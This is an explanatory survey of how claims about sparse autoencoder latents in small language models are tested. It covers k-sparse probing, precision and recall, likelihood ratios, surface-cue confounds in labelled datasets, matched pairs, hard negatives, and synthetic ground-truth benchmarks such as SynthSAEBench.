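# Testing claims about sparse autoencoder features in small language models: tasks, baselines and metrics

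## What a claim about an SAE feature says, and when a test of it is informative

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts on which one unit of the dictionary switches on, give the unit a name such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms", and often treat that name as a fact about the language model. The name needs to be tested, and common tests differ widely in how well they can determine whether it is right.

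A latent is one unit of an SAE, with an activation value on each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, which assumes without testing that a latent matches a feature. A feature claim is a statement that a given latent detects, represents or causally carries a named concept. Most evidence on such claims comes from small transformer language models, which range from toy size to about 2 or 3 billion parameters.

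### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

At every layer, a transformer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token of its input. Each layer adds its output to the token's residual stream, a single vector carried through the whole model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 and 410 million parameters and residual streams of 512 and 1,024 entries.

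Activations are hard to interpret because a single entry of an activation vector, or a single neuron inside a layer, often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The features interfere little as long as few are active at once.

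Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can have mixed responses for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

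An SAE looks for the directions. In the baseline design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into latent activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z_i = \max\big(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - c) + t_i\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder compares the activation vector with a detecting vector $e_i$ for each latent $i$ and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by $z_i$, the strength of that latent on the token. Training sets all of these vectors, along with the shared offset $c$ and the separate offsets $t_i$. There are usually far more latents than entries in $x$: Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512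 neurons. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Researchers want to keep L0 low. L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero value on a token, and it is usually reported as an average over many tokens. The loss uses the sum of the activations (L1) instead, because the slope of L0 is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent therefore can't minimize it directly. But the L1 penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly on. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a TopK encoder, which fixes L0 in advance by keeping the $k$ largest latents on each token and setting the rest to zero.

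This loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. Good reconstruction at a low L0 is therefore not evidence that any particular latent has been named correctly.

### Four claims behind one label

Someone who calls a unit "the Arabic-script latent" may mean that it activates when Arabic script is present (detection), that it stays off otherwise (specificity), that its direction is one the model represents (match), or that the model's output depends on it (use). Bricken and colleagues tested most of these claims for one latent in their one-layer transformer, and the evidence differed between claims.

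Specificity was good. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, more than 600 times its overall share. That figure rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Detection was weaker, because the latent missed the prefix "al-" in several examples, where a different latent fired, and usually fired only on the last token when one Arabic character took up several. To test whether the model used the latent, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations (an ablation), which made the model's predictions of Arabic tokens worse.

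Match is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody has a list of the directions that a real language model represents. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from another random seed and found a latent there whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original latent. The original is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both networks saw the same data, so the result is weaker evidence against another possibility they raise, that a dictionary might reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to how the network works. They say they chose the latent because script is easy to check with Unicode ranges, whereas a latent for fantasy games would have no comparable check.

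In other cases too, one claim about a latent holds while another fails. In their work on the two Pythia models, Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents fire on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent mainly makes the model less likely to predict a following "s". The label "apostrophe latent" is therefore right about specificity but wrong about detection, and the effect of removing the latent suggests a narrower label.

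*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions. A latent may predict a text's sentiment, help steer the model towards a sentiment, or represent the sentiment the model itself assigns to the text, and each claim needs its own test. A latent that predicts a label well may not be a variable the model uses.

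### Probing with a few latents

The commonest test of detection and specificity is k-sparse probing: a linear classifier has to recognise the concept from only $k$ units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied it to the neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers have since moved it to SAE latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests, run it on 35 yes-or-no tasks such as telling a profession from a biography or a language from a document:

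1. Take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each with a label $y$ (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), and cut them to 128 tokens.
2. Run the language model, encode its activations with the SAE, and average each latent over the tokens of a text. Each text is now one vector $z$.
3. On the training texts, compute for each latent the difference between its mean on positive texts and its mean on negative texts, $\Delta_i = |\bar{z}_i^{\,(y=1)} - \bar{z}_i^{\,(y=0)}|$. Keep the set $S$ of the $k$ latents with the largest difference.
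4. Fit a logistic regression on those latents alone: $P(y=1) = \sigma\big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i\big)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Score the fitted classifier on the test texts, which played no part in steps 3 and 4.

The difference in means is a shortcut, because with thousands of latents there are too many subsets of size $k$ to try them all. For $k=1$, trying every latent takes little compute, and Gao and colleagues fit a separate one-latent classifier to each latent on each of 61 tasks and keep the best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies k-sparse probing to artificial activations, where the label is whether a known feature is firing.

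A probe's score directly tests a claim about one latent only when the probe uses a single latent ($k=1$). At $k=20$, a good score may depend on the latents together. Averaging activations over a text also makes the result less specific. Gurnee and colleagues observe that a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs, because French text contains both.

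The score itself comes from four counts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test texts are French and that a one-latent probe for French gives these answers:

| | Probe answers "French" | Probe answers "not French" |
|---|---|---|
| Text is French | 120 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) |
| Text is not French | 5 false positives (FP) | 795 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, (TP + TN) divided by the number of texts, which is 91.5% here. Precision is the share of "French" answers that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), which is 96%. Recall is the share of French texts that the probe finds, TP / (TP + FN), which is 60%. The accuracy makes the probe look better than it is, since a classifier that always answered "not French" would score 80%.

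Precision and recall correspond roughly to specificity and detection, and comparing them helps show how a unit differs from its label. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high precision with low recall may mean that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit responds to several unrelated things, or to a broader feature than the label describes. The 81% figure for Arabic script is precision measured over tokens.

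The same two measures can show how well a written description predicts where a latent fires. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" covers all of those places, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers every other "stop", where the latent does not fire. A scoring method that weighted recall heavily gave this description a high score.

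### What a passed test is worth

A high score supports a claim only to the extent that the score would have been lower had the claim been false. Every test has two pass rates, one for true claims and one for false claims, and their quotient is the likelihood ratio of a pass:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after it passes a test equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for true claims to the pass rate for false ones. If a lenient test passes 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is 1.06, and a pass raises a 50% belief to about 51%. A stricter test that passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones wrongly rejects more true claims, but its ratio is 8, so a pass raises the same belief to about 89%.

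The effect of a failure depends on the ratio between the failure rates of true and false claims. On the lenient test, 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones fail, so a failure lowers belief in a claim from 50% to 33%, a much larger change than a pass produces. On the strict test, a failure lowers it from 50% to 18%. A test is informative if at least one of its results is much more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse.

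A 50% prior is generous for a latent picked from tens of thousands. If the prior is 1%, a pass on the strict test raises it only to about 7%. Searching through many latents also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 20 unrelated latents each have an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass 88% of the time. Testing the chosen latent on held-out texts corrects for this luck, because the latent has to pass again on new data. It doesn't rule out that the latent tracks some other property that accompanies the concept in both the training and test texts.

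How often false claims pass therefore depends heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues use the concept "is a politician". If the negatives are random tokens, a unit for people in general passes, because few random tokens refer to people who are not politicians. A unit for any political content passes if all the examples are names of people. Testing a claim about politicians therefore requires both random tokens and names of non-politicians as negatives. If one kind is missing, adding more examples of the other does not rule out the corresponding false claim.

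Researchers can often search for false positives directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that fire more on reasoning text than on other text, which seems to support the label "reasoning". They then inserted a few of the tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 configurations from several families of large language models, 45% to 90% of the latents fired anyway. A latent that responds to such tokens would also fire more on reasoning text, so the first comparison can't distinguish it from a latent for reasoning, but the insertion test can. The result comes from larger models, but the logic of the test also applies to small ones.

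Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly grade evidence for descriptions of latents. They consider the evidence weak when a label is based on selected activating examples, moderate when it correctly predicts unseen positives and negatives, and stronger when it holds up against hard negatives and counterexamples.

### Whether the model can do the task

The language model sets a limit on all of this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, state the condition directly: for an analysis of a model on a task to mean much, the model should generally do the task well. Their scores, for answers without any worked examples in the prompt, show how far small models differ:

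| Model (parameters) | Completing a sentence with the right name | Multiple choice on the colour of an object | Addition | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million) | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

On the colour questions, GPT-2 small scores far below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters, so it probably failed to produce a usable answer most of the time. If a search for an addition latent in this model finds nothing, the model itself may not compute addition, so the result is weak evidence about the SAE. To avoid this problem, Karvonen and colleagues restrict some tests to items the model gets right. One of these tests keeps only questions the model answers correctly in every ordering of the options.

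When Qwen-2.5 answers every colour question correctly, a test can't relate a latent to success or failure because there are no errors to compare with the correct answers. Tests that change the input or the activations can still be informative. Competence matters less for claims about what a model represents, since a model may represent the topic of a text, and a probe can detect this, even if the model can't name the topic when asked. A claim that the model uses a feature to produce a behaviour does require the model to show that behaviour.

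A few small models recur in this research, mostly for practical reasons. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer because it probably has fewer features to find, takes little compute to train for a long time, and lets each latent affect the output almost linearly. They add that this near-linearity may make their results less likely to generalise to deeper models. GPT-2 small has been studied for years, and Gao and colleagues released a full set of SAEs for it. The Pythia models come in a range of sizes, so researchers can compare results across scale; SAEBench first used Pythia-70M and later Pythia-160M. SAEBench also uses Gemma-2-2B, which can do more of the tasks that people want to study and for which other researchers had already published SAEs with up to a million latents. Conclusions from one end of this range may not hold at the other. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2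 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

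## Semantic classification tasks and the surface cues that can solve them

In a semantic task, researchers take natural text already labelled by meaning and look for latents that reproduce the labels. Such text is plentiful, and labels such as "French", "sport", "positive review" and "nurse" resemble the names people give to latents. But a nurse's biography usually contains the word "nurse", so a good score may only show that a latent responds to that word.

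### How labelled text becomes a test

Karvonen and colleagues draw their 35 tasks from five public datasets. Each one suits a different claim, and each has cues that could solve much of the task without it:

| Dataset | Label | Possible surface cue | What a latent could show beyond the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament texts) | Language | Short common words such as "que" or "und" | A response to the whole language |
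| GitHub | Programming language | Keywords such as "def" | A response to code without the usual keywords |
| AG News | Topic of an article | "football", "shares" | A response to articles that lack the typical words |
| Amazon reviews | Product category, or positive or negative rating | "terrible", "love" | A response to the verdict, even in "not bad at all" |
| Bias in Bios | Profession of the person in a biography | "nurse", "she" | A response to the work described, whoever does it |

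The labels are often derived from something else, such as a star rating. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tests single latents in Pythia-70M, contrasts one-star and five-star reviews. This excludes mixed reviews, which would be the hardest to classify from a few strong adjectives.

Researchers also clean the data. *AbsTopK* (2025) turns datasets with several classes into yes-or-no tasks with at least 20% positives, and drops the first 150 characters of every GitHub file, which often contain comments and licence notices. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes duplicates, including test texts that also occur in the training data. This cleaning does not remove words that are typical of a class and appear throughout its texts. The basic setup has changed little, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still uses the same sample sizes and text-length limit.

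Mean pooling averages each latent over a text's tokens, which hides where in the text the latent fired. In a 60-token text, a latent that reaches 12 on the word "nurse" and stays at zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.2, and so does a latent that sits at 0.2 on every token. The first looks like a word detector and the second like a response to the text as a whole, but the probe receives the same number for both. Taking the maximum instead would give 12 and 0.2, which separates them but favours the word detector. Karvonen and colleagues tried both and kept the mean because its accuracy was slightly higher, but that higher accuracy is not evidence that the mean tests feature claims better.

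### A human category may not be one unit

The four topics of AG News (world, sports, business, and science and technology) suit a news site, but there is no obvious reason for a language model to represent each one with a single direction. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studied a favourable case, an existing BERT-base model with about 110 million parameters that had been trained to sort articles into these topics. The paper's SAE had 6,144 latents, with eight active on each token.

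Many of the latents they show are far narrower than a topic. One fires on the first number in the score of a match, one on the Nintendo Wii and DS, one on discussion of hostages and one on the Space Shuttle. A one-latent probe for sports might well pick the latent for scores, which would have high precision but miss every article that gives no score. Its low recall may only mean that no single latent matches the label "sports", so it would not show that the SAE had failed or that the model lacks information about sport. A probe with 20 latents could still classify sports articles well by combining several narrow ones.

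How well a name fits a latent also depends on activation strength. The shuttle latent's strongest activations are all on text about the Space Shuttle, but it also activates more weakly on mentions of Star Trek fans and on the verb "shuttled". Another latent fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. A mean-pooled probe uses the full range of activations, so a name taken from the top examples describes only the upper part of what the probe uses.

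### Labels that single words can predict

Topic labels are particularly easy to predict from vocabulary. *FrenchNews-7* (2026), which involves no SAEs, tests whether a classifier of French news articles relies on the subject or on traces of the publisher. It applies integrated gradients, a method that divides a classifier's output among its input tokens, to 199 articles. The top tokens for sport included "football", "match" and "psg" (a Paris football club), and those for politics included "gouvernement" and "macron". Only four tokens could identify a publisher, and masking them changed no prediction.

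This is reassuring for a news classifier, which is supposed to use words about the subject. But it gives less support to the claim that a latent represents sport, because a latent that fires only on "football" and "match" could also pass.

The best-documented case concerns Bias in Bios, which gives a profession and a gender for each biography. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it to test SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on an ambiguous set that contained only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT proceeds in four steps:

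1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, and keep the influential ones. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers rejected 55 and 43 of them, for example because a latent promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
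3. Set the rejected latents to zero while the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set with those latents still at zero.

The results on the balanced set, in percent, were as follows. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so the ideal value is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession: Pythia-70M | Profession: Gemma-2-2B | Gender: Pythia-70M | Gender: Gemma-2-2B | Worst group: Pythia-70M | Worst group: Gemma-2-2B |
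|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining performs nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without any labels that separate gender from profession. Removing the same number of random latents has no effect, so the choice of latents matters. These results suggest but do not establish that the SAE had isolated the model's concept of gender.

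A later reanalysis of the Pythia-70M experiment points to a simpler explanation. Ten of the 55 rejected latents belong to an SAE on the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer. The embedding of "she" is the same in every sentence, so these latents can respond to tokens but not to context. Removing only these ten helped the worst group more than removing only the other 45. It gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5%.

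The reanalysis also dropped the SAE altogether. Deleting pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts, and then training an ordinary probe on layer 1, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. The same procedure on layer 4, which the original experiment used, gave 86.5% accuracy. On a different model, a probe that saw only embeddings reached 92.7%. Such a probe has a weight vector $w$ and averages the embeddings $e(x_t)$ of the tokens in a text, so its score is

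$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e(x_t)$$

Each token contributes a fixed amount regardless of its position, so the probe is a weighted word count. If a word count can tell professors from nurses, the task can't show that a latent represents anything more than words. A word count's success would be unsurprising given examples from the dataset, such as a nurse's biography that contains "Nursing Assistant", "Staff Nurse" and "Nurse Manager".

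SHIFT removed the cue it was meant to remove, and a person could find the right latents by reading about them. But the experiment is weak evidence for the broader claim, because a latent for the word "she" would have worked nearly as well as a latent for gender.

### A spurious cue in the training data

The SHIFT researchers planted their misleading cue, but Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found one by accident in their 2024 Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they present as preliminary. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts on a biological topic, using an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than those in most SAE tests.

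One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headings. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. Formatting predicted the label in these data even though it has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

A test based only on labels would have supported the name "harmless request" for this latent. It would also have given a reason to keep the latent, because removing it and retraining the classifier lowered performance on several of the generated datasets, though it made no clear difference on a dataset labelled "human". When the researchers added text of this kind to harmful prompts, classifiers on latents and on raw activations both labelled almost all of them harmless. The fault was therefore in the data rather than in the SAE, and the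 SAE made it visible to a person.

Maximum pooling, which takes each latent's maximum activation over the prompt, gave the best results on the generated data, while using only the last token did better on the "human" dataset. The researchers are unsure why, but they suggest that maximum pooling, which supplies about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, may let the classifier overfit to peculiarities of the generated text.

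### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two texts with the same meaning in different forms. If a latent tracks the meaning, it should fire on both. The test becomes stronger with a second pair that keeps the forms and removes the meaning. Take a latent that someone has named "subtraction":

| Text | Subtraction? | Form | If the latent tracks subtraction | If it tracks digits joined by a hyphen | Activation (invented) |
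|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8-3" | Yes | Symbols | On | On | 12 |
| "Eight minus three" | Yes | Words | On | Off | 1 |
| "The home side won 8-3" | No | Symbols | Off | On | 10 |
| "Eight players and three coaches" | No | Words | Off | Off | 0 |

Write $a_{mf}$ for the activation, with $m=1$ for subtraction and $f=1$ for symbols. The effect of meaning is the average change when the meaning changes and the form stays the same, and the effect of form is the reverse:

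$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11}-a_{01}) + (a_{10}-a_{00})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 + 1) = 1.5$$

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11}-a_{10}) + (a_{01}-a_{00})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(11 + 10) = 10.5$$

Form affects the latent's activation seven times as much as meaning does, so the latent's name is wrong. The latent would have passed a task with written sums as positives and ordinary prose as negatives, because the comparison would have been 12 with 0. The first two texts are enough to show that form matters, but the football score is needed to rule out a latent for subtraction in symbols. A real test would average over many such sets, since any one sentence may be unusual.

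An exploratory series of posts by one author on the forum LessWrong tests real latents with matched texts. The author describes the work as small-scale replication rather than new findings. *A black box made less opaque part 2* uses GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), SAEs with 24,576 latents and 241 sets of texts in seven categories. Most sets express one idea in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". To find "specialist" latents, the author counted the texts of a given category and form on which a latent's activation was at least 5, then subtracted the number of texts on other topics that met the same threshold.

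The top specialists mostly differed between forms of the same topic, whereas they should have been the same if they tracked meaning. The author compared the top five latents for each pair of forms within a topic and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. The mean score was 0.13. Two lists with one latent in common score 1/9, or 0.11, so a typical pair shared about one of its five specialists. For simple arithmetic, latent 7029 ranked first on the symbolic form and latent 4163 ranked first on both worded forms.

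*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the next part of the series, repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B, which is well above the size range for small models. The overlap was 0.151 for GPT-2 small and 0.181 for Gemma. The author concludes that specialists in both models mainly detect syntax.

That conclusion is plausible for arithmetic but less secure for the other categories, because changing the form sometimes removes the concept. The three "forms" of non-English text are Spanish, French and German, and a good set of language detectors should have a separate latent for each. In the social-media style category, the third form of "omg that's so funny" is "That's very funny", which is no longer in that style. Low overlap in such cases is not evidence that a latent is misnamed.

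The results also changed when the author compared all latents together. In GPT-2 small, texts on the same topic in different forms had a cosine similarity of 0.50, against 0.14 for texts on different topics (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). The gap was smaller in Gemma, at 0.825 against 0.695 in the post's table, although the post's text gives 0.93 and 0.80. The author suggests that a few strong latents detect form while the broad pattern across latents reflects meaning. Shared vocabulary could also produce part of this result, since Python code and its pseudocode contain many of the same words.

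The series also had trouble with model competence. The author wanted to know whether an active arithmetic latent is associated with correct answers, but GPT-2 small continued "2+2" with more copies of "+2" and failed all ten completions in the published sample. The second part reports near-zero accuracy, and the third reports no correct answers. Gemma then solved all the same problems, which left no wrong answers for comparison, so the author had to add harder problems.

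### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that lacks the concept but shares its most likely surface cues, like the football score above. For a latent named "Portuguese", useful hard negatives are an English text about the Portuguese language, which shares the subject, and a Spanish translation, which shares many word forms. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on such texts. AI agents try to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, another model above the small range. The agents write their own test texts before they choose.

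One agent's candidate latent for Portuguese reached an activation of 26.33 on a Portuguese sentence, 1.80 on its Spanish translation, and 0 on both its English translation and an English text about Portugal. These results rule out the possibility that the latent detects the subject matter or Romance languages in general. Another agent also compared Portuguese text with its English translation, but it ignored the result and chose a latent that reached 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English.

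The other concepts show how specific a hard negative needs to be. A candidate for "cat" reached 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". It was evidently responding to the letters, and the agent rejected it. A candidate for clinical symptoms reached 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The likely cue was the format of a clinical document, which a test with only non-medical negatives would have missed.

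The final evaluation uses AUROC, the probability that a latent responds more strongly to a random positive text than to a random negative one. Tan and colleagues pool the hard negatives with unrelated texts, which can make the test easier. For example, if a latent can't distinguish four hard negatives from the positives but perfectly separates eight unrelated texts from them, its AUROC is still (8 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 12, or 0.83. The AUROC for the hard negatives alone would be 0.5, the value for guessing.

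Pooling over tokens matters here too. In one negative text, a single Portuguese loanword raised a latent's activation to 5.56, above its typical level in real Portuguese sentences. Taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.969. Averaging the three highest token activations reduced the effect of a single loanword and raised the AUROC to 1.000.

Researchers can also generate hard negatives automatically. To test reasoning latents, Ma and colleagues inserted tokens suspected of activating them into text without reasoning. The average rise in activation ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations across configurations.

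### Transfer to a new dataset

Matched pairs and hard negatives require a guess about the cue. Testing on a dataset from another source avoids this, because a cue peculiar to the first dataset should stop working. The LessWrong author first picked specialists on one set of texts, then ran them on the matched sets. Most responded only weakly, even in the categories they had seemed to represent. The exceptions were categories with distinctive symbols, such as emojis and mathematical operators, so the original specialists had probably depended on particular wording.

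Classifiers trained on latents can also transfer better than those trained on raw activations. One dataset in the Anthropic study contained the prompts from another dataset, converted into different languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). On the converted prompts, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the one on raw activations, and this gap was wider than on the original prompts. Specific English words can't explain that result, but a request for academic formatting might still be a usable cue after translation.

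The new data therefore have to break the link between the cue and the label. The balanced biographies in the SHIFT experiment broke it for gender, and accuracy on profession fell to 61.9% for Pythia-70M. But the word "nurse" remained a good predictor of profession in both sets. Likewise, a latent for "football" would probably transfer from one newspaper to another. Tasks with fewer obvious vocabulary cues help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes some among its 113 datasets, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page.

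## Synthetic tasks and what known features make it possible to check

Semantic tasks don't test whether SAE features match the directions a real model uses, because those directions are unknown. In a synthetic task, researchers make the data and know what went into them. Some synthetic tasks don't use a language model. Instead, a program adds up known directions to produce artificial activations, and an SAE has to recover the directions. Others use a small transformer, either trained on data that follow a rule, such as the moves of a board game, or built so that its computation is easy to read. With artificial activations, researchers know all the correct directions, but the activations may not resemble those of a real network. A trained transformer is a real network, but knowing the rule behind its data doesn't tell researchers how it represents that rule.

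### Building an activation from a known list

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a standard set of artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $f_i$ of length 1 and a firing rate $p_i$. The program produces one activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number $g_i$ for every feature from a bell curve. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
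2. Switch feature $i$ on if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a cut-off on the bell curve. A feature that fires 40% of the time has a cut-off of 0.25, and one that fires 0.05% of the time has a cut-off of 3.29.
3. Draw a strength $s_i$ for each active feature, usually around 4 or 5. Features that are off have strength 0.
4. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees with four children per parent. A child goes to zero unless its parent is on, only one child of a parent may stay on, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
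5. Add everything up, with a constant offset $m$:

$$x = m + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

The hierarchy lets a child feature fire only when its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Children would therefore fire too rarely without a correction. If a parent fires on 10% of samples and its child should fire on 2%, the program draws the child at a rate of 20%, plus an increase to allow for competition between siblings. Firing rates fall from 40% to 0.05% along a power law, much as word frequencies do. About 34 features are active at a time.

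With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the features have to overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many features that model really has, so the estimate shows only that this much overlap could occur in a real model.

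### Two scores against the answer key

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their measure of matching directions the "mean correlation coefficient", or MCC. That abbreviation usually stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures something else, so the name GT-MCC (GT for "ground truth") is safer. GT-MCC pairs latents with features one to one, picks the pairing $M$ with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

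$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |f_i \cdot d_j|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. Suppose that two latents have these similarities to three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Latent B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

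The best pairing matches feature 1 with latent B and feature 2 with latent A, so GT-MCC is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.75. Latent A, which mixes two features, lowers the score.

GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right time. It assigns each latent to its closest feature, counts the latent as "on" whenever its activation is above zero, and compares this with the samples on which the feature really fired. The comparison gives a precision $P$ and a recall $R$ for each latent, which F1 combines into one number:

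$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The French probe described earlier has an F1 of 0.74. GT-F1 is the average F1 over all latents. It allows two latents to share a feature, so latents A and B would both be scored as detectors of feature 1. An SAE with many duplicate latents could therefore score well, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report the fraction of latents that don't share their feature with another latent.

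GT-MCC tests the claim of match, and GT-F1 tests detection and specificity together. The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature more variable, GT-MCC rose and GT-F1 fell for every type of SAE. Occasional very strong firings make a direction easier to find, but very weak firings are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

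Neither score fully measures what an SAE leaves out. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so it could reach a GT-MCC of 1 and still miss 12,288 features.

### A gap that missing information can't explain

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, with an L0 between 15 and 45. A Matryoshka SAE reached the highest GT-F1, about 0.88. In this type, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. Dense probes, linear classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels, reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

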